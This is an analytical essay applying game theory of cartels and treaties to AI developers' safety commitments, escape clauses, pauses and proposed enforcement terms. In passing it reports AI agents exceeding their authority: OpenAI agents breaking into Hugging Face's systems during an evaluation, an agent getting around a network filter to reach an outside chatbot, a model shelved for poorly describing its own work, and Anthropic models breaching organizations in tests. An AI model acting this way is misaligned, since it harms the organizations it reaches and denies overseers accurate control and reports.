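Many of the agreements that held rewarded members for complying as well as threatening to punish them for cheating. In 1911, the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (on behalf of Canada) signed a treaty to save the North Pacific fur seal. It banned hunting seals at sea, a wasteful practice that only Japan and Canada had relied on. In return, the United States and Russia, which hunted the seals at their breeding grounds on land, gave Japan and Canada a share of the skins. The treaty lasted three decades, until Japan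 withdrew.

Cartels used similar payments to deal with unplanned changes. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less than its quota. Levenstein and Suslow's 2011 study finds that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may be partly a symptom, since a cartel already in trouble has more cheating to punish. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that an agreement would last if its members could respond to a breach only by racing.

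Most of these agreements also made breaches easy to see. Under the fur seal treaty, officials from any member country could board another member's ships if they suspected illegal hunting. Seven of the 19 industries in the cartel case studies used a joint sales agency, which took pricing decisions away from the members. Others sent their figures to an outside company that combined them and circulated the totals.

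Suspicion of cheating didn't have to end cooperation. American sugar refiners ran an institute where a company accused of cheating could present evidence of its innocence. A similar process could help when an honest safety test looks like a breach. Members of the bromine cartel negotiated payments for violations instead of starting price wars. Under the fur seal treaty, any country could end the whole agreement with nine months' notice after a violation, but only if the members had failed to agree on a remedy.

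Finally, lasting agreements had a way to deal with outsiders. The fur seal treaty included every country that mattered, and the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive. Nineteenth-century American salt producers had neither advantage. They tried fixing prices, limiting output and dividing up territory, but new producers could always enter the market, and each arrangement collapsed within a year or two.

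## What AI companies wrote and did when commitments became costly

Many of the treaties and cartels that lasted included plans for dealing with outsiders and cheats. The largest AI developers have also planned for them, with clauses that let a company loosen its own commitments when its rivals are less careful or too close behind.

### Terms that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company will handle models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

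A section on marginal risk says that if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system "without instituting comparable safeguards", it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced these terms in April 2025, also uses the word "may", so lowering the safeguards is optional.

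Anthropic began with a firmer promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards were inadequate for what the model could do. In October 2024 it added a clause much like OpenAI's. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

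In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organizations in the field adopt similar ones.

| | What has to be true of rivals | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | One releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, but keep them above the rival's |
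| Anthropic (2026) | One is ahead or not far behind | Carry on instead of pausing |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | They don't adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt its own |

Google DeepMind's condition resembles the Montreal Protocol's rule that the treaty would take effect only once enough countries had ratified it. But the company gave no number, so its rivals can't tell how many of them have to join before the commitment binds it.

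Anthropic's condition, as Semafor describes it, depends on how capable rivals are, so a competitor that is close behind frees Anthropic from pausing whether that competitor is careful or reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, by contrast, a leader waits when its lead is small and races when it is large. A short wait is worthwhile there because the leader expects its rival to slow down after catching up. A company that expects its rival to keep racing has little reason to give up a small lead. The median leader on Epoch AI's index has stayed on top for about seven weeks, so a pause that requires a significant lead may seldom be required.

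### How an escape clause helps a promise, and how one breach spreads

An escape clause limits what a lab loses if it waits and its rival releases first. In Aumann's game, a lab that is 80 percent sure its rival will wait still releases, because it expects 7.8 from releasing and 7.2 from waiting. Suppose a clause lets the lab follow quickly if the rival goes first, and that this raises its payoff in that case from 0 to 5. Waiting is then worth 8.2, so the lab keeps its promise even though it trusts its rival no more than before.

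Rivals can also infer from the clause that going first may not keep them ahead for long. In that respect the clause works like a trigger strategy, although a weak one if the company says only that it "may" respond.

One company's breach can lower the standard everywhere. For example, three developers might have safeguards that each stop 90 percent of attempts to misuse their models when a fourth releases a similar model with safeguards that stop 40 percent. If the three have clauses like OpenAI's, each may drop to anything above 40 percent. The clause requires them to stay more protective than the fourth developer, even if it later improves, but doesn't specify when, or whether, they must return to 90 percent.

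Whether this makes the world much more dangerous depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will look for the least protected model, so three more poorly protected models may add little risk. But when models can cause harm on their own, each poorly controlled one adds another chance of an accident. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore be much easier to meet for misuse than for loss of control.

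A lab can also use a clause as an excuse for a breach. In the two-lab example, a lab that breaches loses 36 in future cooperation. If it claims that a rival had already lowered its safeguards, and others accept the claim half the time, the expected loss falls to 18. The lab then goes ahead with a release worth 30, which the threat of retaliation would otherwise have prevented.

### Who decides that a clause applies

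OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. No outside body has to agree that a rival's safeguards fell short. So the people who judge whether the clause applies work for the company that would benefit from using it, and they are most likely to face the question when a model is ready for release.

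Competitors would have to rely largely on what a developer had published to judge whether it had kept its commitments. If it releases a model without documentation, they can't easily tell whether it skipped the safeguards or only failed to document them.

Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether a deployment's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The conditions of the marginal-risk clause don't apply to this step, so a competitor's careless release could make ordinary safeguards look adequate without anyone having to announce an adjustment.

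The framework's strictest term has a similar weakness. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Since OpenAI writes the standard, it also controls when the halt ends. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the new version, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The critique concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because of how it handles the level of assurance.

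The people who make a company's safety judgments can also change. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Outsiders can't determine which account is right, but a rival relying on OpenAI's judgments would want to know who was making them.

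The law now covers some of these commitments. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that relates its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. The California act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company under such a law therefore has more reason to rewrite a published promise than to break it, which makes Ray's distinction between reneging on an agreement and declining to renew it relevant here.

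### The 2023 commitments to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the broadest study of whether companies kept their promises. It covers 16 companies, the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

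The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent, and Apple scored 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the others. Some of that gap may reflect the terms of the commitments rather than the companies' effort, since several of the lower-scoring companies don't develop the kind of model that the commitments mainly concern.

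The differences between indicators are more useful for the best-response test than the ranking of companies.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information on risks through a forum | 7 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
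| Test for all the risks the commitments list | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which is also how it sells them. Every company belonged to a forum, but fewer than half showed that the forum shared anything about risks. This fits the view that companies keep promises that cost them little, although it falls short of proving it, because the promises that look expensive are often also the ones a company would keep quiet about. Security for model weights, the numbers that encode a trained model, shows the difficulty. Eleven companies scored zero on it, but describing such security in detail could help a thief. (The abstract of the study gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent and the results section gives 22.9. Only the lower figure is compatible with the scores reported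 for individual companies.)

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. A one can also overstate what a company did. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92 percent, but half of the companies met the commitment because they didn't make audio or visual models. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with those steps.

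The study's main limitation on the question of releases is that none of its 30 indicators measures whether a company delayed or withheld a model. The closest indicator covers the power of trust and safety teams. Google and Inflection received credit for it because they had built safety assessments into their launch process and authorized the teams to act against malicious users. OpenAI had the top score overall but did not receive credit for this indicator. The study therefore measures whether companies documented the routine parts of their promises, and a company could score 100 percent without ever having faced a release decision in which keeping a promise meant giving something up.

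### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

One of the 2023 commitments was to publish reports on significant new models, including their limitations and safety test results. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the usual short report, until about three weeks later. Critics said the card had too little detail, and Google published a fuller technical report only in June.

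Google told TechCrunch that it had not yet published a model card because it considered the release experimental (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, April 2025). It said it had tested the model and would document it when the model became generally available. This is a possible reading of the White House commitment, which did not specify exactly when a report was due. But the public could already use the model, and developers could pay for access to it before the card appeared. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments.

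Writing a model card takes staff time, and waiting for the card would have delayed the model's release by perhaps three weeks. Google was trying to overtake OpenAI at the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to the top of a popular ranking. Google therefore probably gained much more by releasing the model before the card than by saving staff time on it. It is also possible that nobody at Google weighed the two and the card was simply late.

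In either case, competitors could see the release at once but not the safety work behind it. The breach, if it was one, drew criticism from journalists and politicians but no visible retaliation from rivals. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI didn't cite Google, so there is no good evidence that Google's omission caused OpenAI's, though the two together look a little like a falling standard.

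### A narrower security standard before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic narrowed a security commitment shortly before the company would have had to meet it. Its policy required a security standard called ASL-3 for models that might substantially help people build chemical or biological weapons. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights from "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

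Protecting model weights from a company's own engineers is hard because many of them need the systems that hold the weights for their work. If Anthropic had not met the old standard, it would have had to restrict its staff, delay the launch or break its commitment. A long delay would have been expensive, because Google held its annual developer conference that week and OpenAI had released its o3 model in April.

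The timing makes it likely that the approaching launch influenced the change, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the original test. The company may have decided that the earlier wording covered more than it had meant to promise. In the same week, it also applied the stricter ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. It had not concluded that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out.

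Anthropic accepted the more demanding category but narrowed its requirements. Rotemberg and Saloner describe a similar solution for cartels, in which members ask less of each other when cheating is most tempting. But a cartel adjusts its price by a rule that all members understand in advance, while Anthropic changed its own obligation alone, days before the launch. A rival would learn that Anthropic takes its written standards seriously enough to amend them before it might breach them, but also that it can't count on those standards staying the same.

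### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

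OpenAI's framework required it to protect a Critical model during development, so these steps were roughly what it had promised. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. Anthropic was slowing some of its work too, and disclosed on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

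On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI began the rollout two days later and restricted access to the most powerful cyber tools. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The September post still links to the April 2025 announcement of the framework, which is weak evidence that the update was unfinished when OpenAI made the decision.

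Outsiders can't tell whether the August pause delayed the launch, or by how much. OpenAI may have used the time for testing it would have needed anyway. The pause shows that the company was willing to interrupt training, but OpenAI went ahead with the release as soon as it judged its own safeguards adequate.

OpenAI paused a second time in September, after an agent in a training run got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. By 25 September it had suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A few days later it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done.

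This case comes closest of all to the situation in the best-response test. OpenAI had paid to develop a model and had a launch date, but held the model back. Google announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after the news broke, so the competition had not stopped.

But OpenAI may have lost little by not launching GPT-6.1 in October as planned. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so it went between two and a half and seven weeks without a new version, depending on the planned October date. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra during that time. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that 6.2 scored 5.2 percent higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If 6.1 would have been a smaller improvement than 6.2, OpenAI gave up a few weeks of selling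 a somewhat better and cheaper product.

The model's defects were also bad for business. A company that pays for an AI agent to work in its systems doesn't want one that exceeds its instructions and describes its work poorly. In the two-lab inequality, the gain from shipping such a model might be small or even negative. If so, a lab would need neither an agreement nor fear of retaliation to hold it back. In its explanation, OpenAI mentions neither a promise to rivals nor a threshold in its framework.

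The length of the training pause is also unclear. Bloomberg calls it brief, but reported on 17 November that OpenAI had "only recently" resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. The pause could have lasted up to about seven weeks.

The replacement was at least as capable. InfoCity reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra was also the company's first public model to reach High in self-improvement, meaning it could noticeably speed up AI research. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests. Its 2025 framework requires only stronger security for a model rated High in self-improvement, so that rating alone gave OpenAI no further reason to wait.

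OpenAI released GPT-6.2 two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. At the time, OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and had postponed its own listing until 2027. Any of these circumstances could have made a longer delay more expensive. The timing could also be a coincidence, since OpenAI releases models so often that a launch will usually fall near some important date.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

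*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) announced several measures that Anthropic had taken on its own. The most prominent was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security work had not progressed enough by January.

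Many outlets reported this, including ABC News in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but their accounts are all based on Amodei's essay. They confirm that he made the statement but add little evidence about what happened inside the company. Outsiders can't check whether the training run would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* includes details that would be odd to invent. It reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The company also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often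 only a few months apart.

But a company gives up less by delaying pretraining than by delaying a release. In the earlier example, breaking a pledge was worth 10 before the training run and 50 once the model worked. Anthropic also continued smaller research during the pause, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the lost time.

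Two other measures are closer to the hard case and received less attention. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, which credits the Anadolu news agency, reports that Anthropic postponed some launches while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model for more testing and monitoring. These models already existed, so the company had already spent most of the money. The report doesn't name the models or give the length of the delays, which makes it impossible to estimate their cost.

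Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with research on more capable ones, with an exception for safety work. This addresses the problem that a company can withhold a finished model from customers and still use it to get ahead. The wait is short, and rivals can't see whether Anthropic observes it, though the outside evaluators who have begun working inside the company might be able to.

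Most of these measures went beyond Anthropic's earlier promises. If Semafor's description of the February policy is right, the policy allowed Anthropic to continue when its lead was small, but Anthropic slowed down anyway. In that case, its written terms were a poor guide to its conduct, as they were before Claude Opus 4, though this time it was more cautious than they required rather than less. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the new measures as experiments and not as permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking its word.

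Self-interest could explain some of this restraint. Better security protects Anthropic's trade secrets. The company had raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing 11 days earlier, so it could afford to wait. Similarly, the debt-free express companies kept their cartel together when the indebted railways could not. Amodei was also asking Congress to regulate the industry, and a company that has already slowed down is a more persuasive advocate.

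Amodei describes one such benefit openly. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. If he is right, restraint can bring a company better staff and push its rivals to follow, so the company gains more by complying. This would work best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy cheaply. It would work less well for a long delay to a finished model, which is expensive to copy.

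Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi partly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decision forced by circumstances in ways that aren't obvious.

Nobody had matched the delay by early December. OpenAI replied within hours with proposals for the industry, but UA.News does not list a delay by OpenAI itself among them. Google had released Gemini Neon, another rival to Anthropic's best models, earlier in November, and thezvi found the early feedback remarkably positive. A few days is too short to judge how rivals will react, particularly when their next training runs may be months away.

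### Incidents, investigators and hidden breaches

It is hard to attribute the companies' restraint in 2026 to any understanding between them. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that embarrassed it publicly. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. A company under such scrutiny benefits from looking careful, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic said that no incident had caused its November delay, but it was under the same investigation, and in July it had disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

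A better test of rivals' influence would need a finished model, a competitor visibly holding back, and no recent scandal. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but Google was launching its own model at the time. OpenAI's decision shows at most that rivals' progress didn't force an immediate release when the product had serious faults and the government was watching.

The retreats are also hard to interpret. Google's late report and Anthropic's narrower standard both came in the spring of 2025, when the companies were releasing models in quick succession, but neither company said a rival's conduct was the reason. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used its marginal-risk clause. This could mean that no rival has triggered it, or that OpenAI has found it easier to set its safeguards without it.

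The record contains only what became public, which depends largely on whether anyone outside the company was affected. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack within days, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The breaches Anthropic disclosed on 30 July dated back to April, according to the Anadolu news agency. These events were accidents, not broken agreements, but they give some idea of how long something can stay private when the company responsible has to find it. Even three extra months of secrecy greatly weakens the threat of retaliation.

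A skipped test or early internal use of a model may harm nobody outside the company, so it could stay hidden for much longer. A company could also quietly hold a model back, and the public would never learn that the model existed.

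## Terms that could make compliance pay

In the two-lab example, a lab with a finished model gains 50 by shipping a quarter early and loses 36 in future cooperation, so it ships. An agreement holds only if its terms close this gap of 14. They can make an early release worth less, speed up the response to a breach, increase the future loss, or add a penalty. The labs can combine these terms, so no single one has to close the whole gap.

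AI companies proposed many such terms in the autumn of 2026. Most would help outsiders see what a company is doing, but hardly any would increase what it would lose by breaking an agreement.

### Making an early release worth less

Staged access lets a lab sell its model to a limited group while evaluators finish their work. Suppose this earns the lab 20 of the 50 it would gain from a full launch. Breaking its promise by launching early would then add only the other 30, so the lab waits. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra when it restricted the most powerful cyber tools.

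The labs would have to agree on how large the first group can be, because a launch to every big corporate customer is effectively a full release. Staged access also protects against some dangers better than others. It can keep a model away from criminals, but a model that exceeds its instructions can do so for a vetted customer too.

A shared threshold sets the same condition for every lab's model. If 20 of the 50 is business that a third company would take during the wait, and that company has to wait too, the lab loses less by complying. But the shared threshold may not make cheating less attractive, because a lab that cheats would be the only one with a new product and could take customers from everyone who waited.

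OpenAI proposed a threshold of this kind on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. His main measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction.

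The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37 percent to 40, then 47. Pachocki expects further powerful abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this range is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants.

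A lab can measure perplexity during pretraining, long before it has a product to launch, and can often predict it from smaller runs. A limit on perplexity could therefore apply while the gain from a breach is still small, closer to the 10 in the earlier training-run example than to the 50 on release day. Perplexity also captures improvements that a cap on computing power would miss. A commenter from METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), prefers it to computing power alone because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

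Pachocki admits several weaknesses. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a lab could stay within the limit and still pull ahead. Labs also train and test on different data. OpenAI's figures come from internal code that outsiders don't have.

Companies usually want a good score on a benchmark, but a lab under a perplexity limit would want a bad one. It could get one by testing on text unlike its training data, so an outside body would probably have to choose the text and run the test.

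The OpenAI chief scientist's proposal for industry AI limits leaves open what milestone would lift the limit, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, which cites Reuters. Until the labs settle those points, they can't say what would count as a breach.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, followed with a broader essay on 30 November. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they call for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as confidence in safety grows. They also say developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Altman and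 Brockman want shared standards so that cautious labs don't lose out to others, but a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), observed that they didn't explain how anyone would enforce them.

Labs might also gain less by shipping early if a delay would help foreign competitors less than many people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American labs closely. When American labs hold back new models, Chinese labs have fewer to learn from, so the delay may shrink the American lead only slightly. This works only if all the leading American labs wait. If one of them ships, Chinese developers can learn from its model, and the labs that waited lose ground to both that lab and the Chinese developers.

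### Finding a breach sooner

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps. Frontier companies would host embedded evaluators, frontier companies in democracies would coordinate on standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to hosting the evaluators, and OpenAI later made the same commitment.

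Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes Anthropic's offer to give evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and to let them publish their conclusions without its editorial control. Anthropic can remove sensitive information, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

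Such evaluators could make hidden breaches much less attractive. In the earlier example, a lab gained 15 a quarter by secretly using a withheld model, and was better off overall if its rival took three quarters to respond. If an evaluator's report leads the rival to respond the next quarter, the lab gains 15 and loses 36, so it complies.

Evaluators would help less with a public launch, which everyone sees anyway. There they would mainly establish whether the promised test was finished and honest, which would reduce the disputes that can start a race by mistake. They might notice launch preparations beforehand, but a company would want to remove sensitive information such as a launch date.

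Hosting evaluators may also help a lab show that its promise is sincere. In Aumann's game, a promise is no evidence of sincerity because a lab that plans to cheat would make it too. According to Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), Anthropic's commitment is credible because it requires the company to spend money and give up confidentiality and managerial freedom. The expense alone isn't enough, since a dishonest lab could also pay to host evaluators, but a lab that plans to cheat has more to fear from their presence.

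Early experience is mixed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic agreed in October to have METR assess its models and practices. In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so rivals learned something of commercial interest within weeks. But thezvi thinks the labs have not given evaluators all the access they promised, because the labs also have intellectual property to protect. This gap is serious because a breach is likely to involve the same systems as a company's trade secrets.

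Rivals also have to believe what the evaluators report. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* disputes METR's independence because a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, one of METR's funders, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties don't show that either evaluator would hide a breach, but a rival deciding whether to hold back a model might reasonably want an evaluator of its own choosing inside Anthropic. Anthropic might want the same in return.

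The hardest term to monitor is a wait before a new model may help build the next one. In Part 2 of his essay, Amodei recommended that a law set this wait at 60 to 90 days, with power for an agency to extend it. Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time each measure would buy:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
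|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

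Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In his example, six more generations of Claude follow once AI is improving itself, so the rule would add 84 days in total.

However, a short wait is easier to keep. The delays in the table also roughly show how much of a lead a lab could gain by ignoring the rule while its rival followed it: a few weeks under the 14-day rule, and possibly several months under the longer one. The longer wait would improve safety more but would need much better monitoring.

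Outsiders can't see this kind of breach. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Satellites can count missiles, but a data center training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

On-site evaluators can do better because they can ask to see which model a research team used and when. They would still have to decide what counts as a violation. Anthropic's rule exempts alignment, security and safety research, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company itself decides which work is exempt and which is capabilities research. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either.

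### Making the future loss larger

A lab that breaks its promise could lose more than its rival's restraint. The other labs might stop sharing warnings about attacks, for example, or governments might buy only from labs in good standing. If the lab loses 1.6 a quarter from exclusion, starting the next quarter, the loss has a present value of 14.4, just enough to close the gap. But the others must be willing to carry out the threat. A government that depends on the excluded lab's models might keep buying them, and rivals that stopped sharing security warnings could put their own customers at risk.

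A rival can also respond by releasing its own finished model. If the rival does this within days and wins back 15 of the 50, an early launch is worth only 35 to the lab, so the lab waits. This is the easiest threat to prepare but the most dangerous to carry out, because it puts two insufficiently tested models on the market instead of one.

A conditional promise needs a condition that rivals might meet. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic first offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would never slow down. An offer to match two named competitors would have had a condition that was easier to meet, and those competitors would have known more about what would make Anthropic slow down.

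Information about accidents could increase the future loss without any new threat. In the example, a joint race is worth 6 a quarter to each lab after allowing for its risks. If both labs conclude from shared incident reports that it is worth only 4, the future loss rises from 36 to 54, and neither ships early. The New Indian Express reports a similar result from a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The player that is behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when it has fewer chips. In Gan's two-country model, though, a threat to join the race can become empty if the race looks too dangerous.

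### Bonds and fines

A bond is money that each lab gives a third party in advance and loses if it breaks the agreement. A fine is money it pays after a breach. In the example, an immediate forfeit of 14 closes the gap if the third party is certain to find the breach. If the chance of finding it is one half, the forfeit has to be 28.

The second figure assumes that the rival always retaliates, even when the third party finds nothing. That is reasonable if the rival can see an early launch but a judge may not accept that the safety test was incomplete. If the rival also misses half of all breaches, the expected future loss falls from 36 to 18. The gap grows to 32, and the forfeit has to be 64.

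| What each half-chance affects | Forfeit needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since everyone finds the breach | 14 |
| The penalty only | 28 |
| The penalty and the rival's response together | 64 |

Mistakes by the judge make a bond more expensive. If the judge catches half of all breaches, the forfeit has to be 28. If the judge also wrongly penalizes one honest release in ten, the forfeit has to be 35, and an honest lab expects to lose 3.5 on each release. If forfeited money went to the rival, the rival would have a reason to make accusations. Paying it into a fund for safety research would remove that reason, but the rival would no longer get compensation for waiting.

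A penalty can also solve the problem of trust if it applies whatever the rival does. Suppose again that a lab that waits while its rival ships ends up 7 worse off than if it had shipped too. If each lab forfeits 15 for shipping early, waiting is better by 1 when the rival waits and by 8 when the rival ships, so the lab doesn't need to trust its rival. If the agreement instead excuses a lab whenever its rival also ships early, the lab has to be more than 87.5 percent sure that its rival will wait for waiting to be the better choice. Raising the forfeit to 21 would lower that threshold to 50 percent.

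An escape clause makes a voluntary promise easier to keep, but it can weaken a financial bond. Without the clause, though, a company may refuse to sign, because the agreement would fine it for responding to another company's cheating.

Delay matters less for fines than for retaliation. Retaliation works only while the labs are still competing, but a court can collect a fine after the competition has ended. If a lab values money received next quarter at 0.98 times the same amount today, a certain fine that arrives two years after the breach needs to be only 16.5 to have the same effect as an immediate fine of 14. Fines therefore have an important advantage if a lab believes that its next release will be decisive, provided that courts still function and the company still exists.

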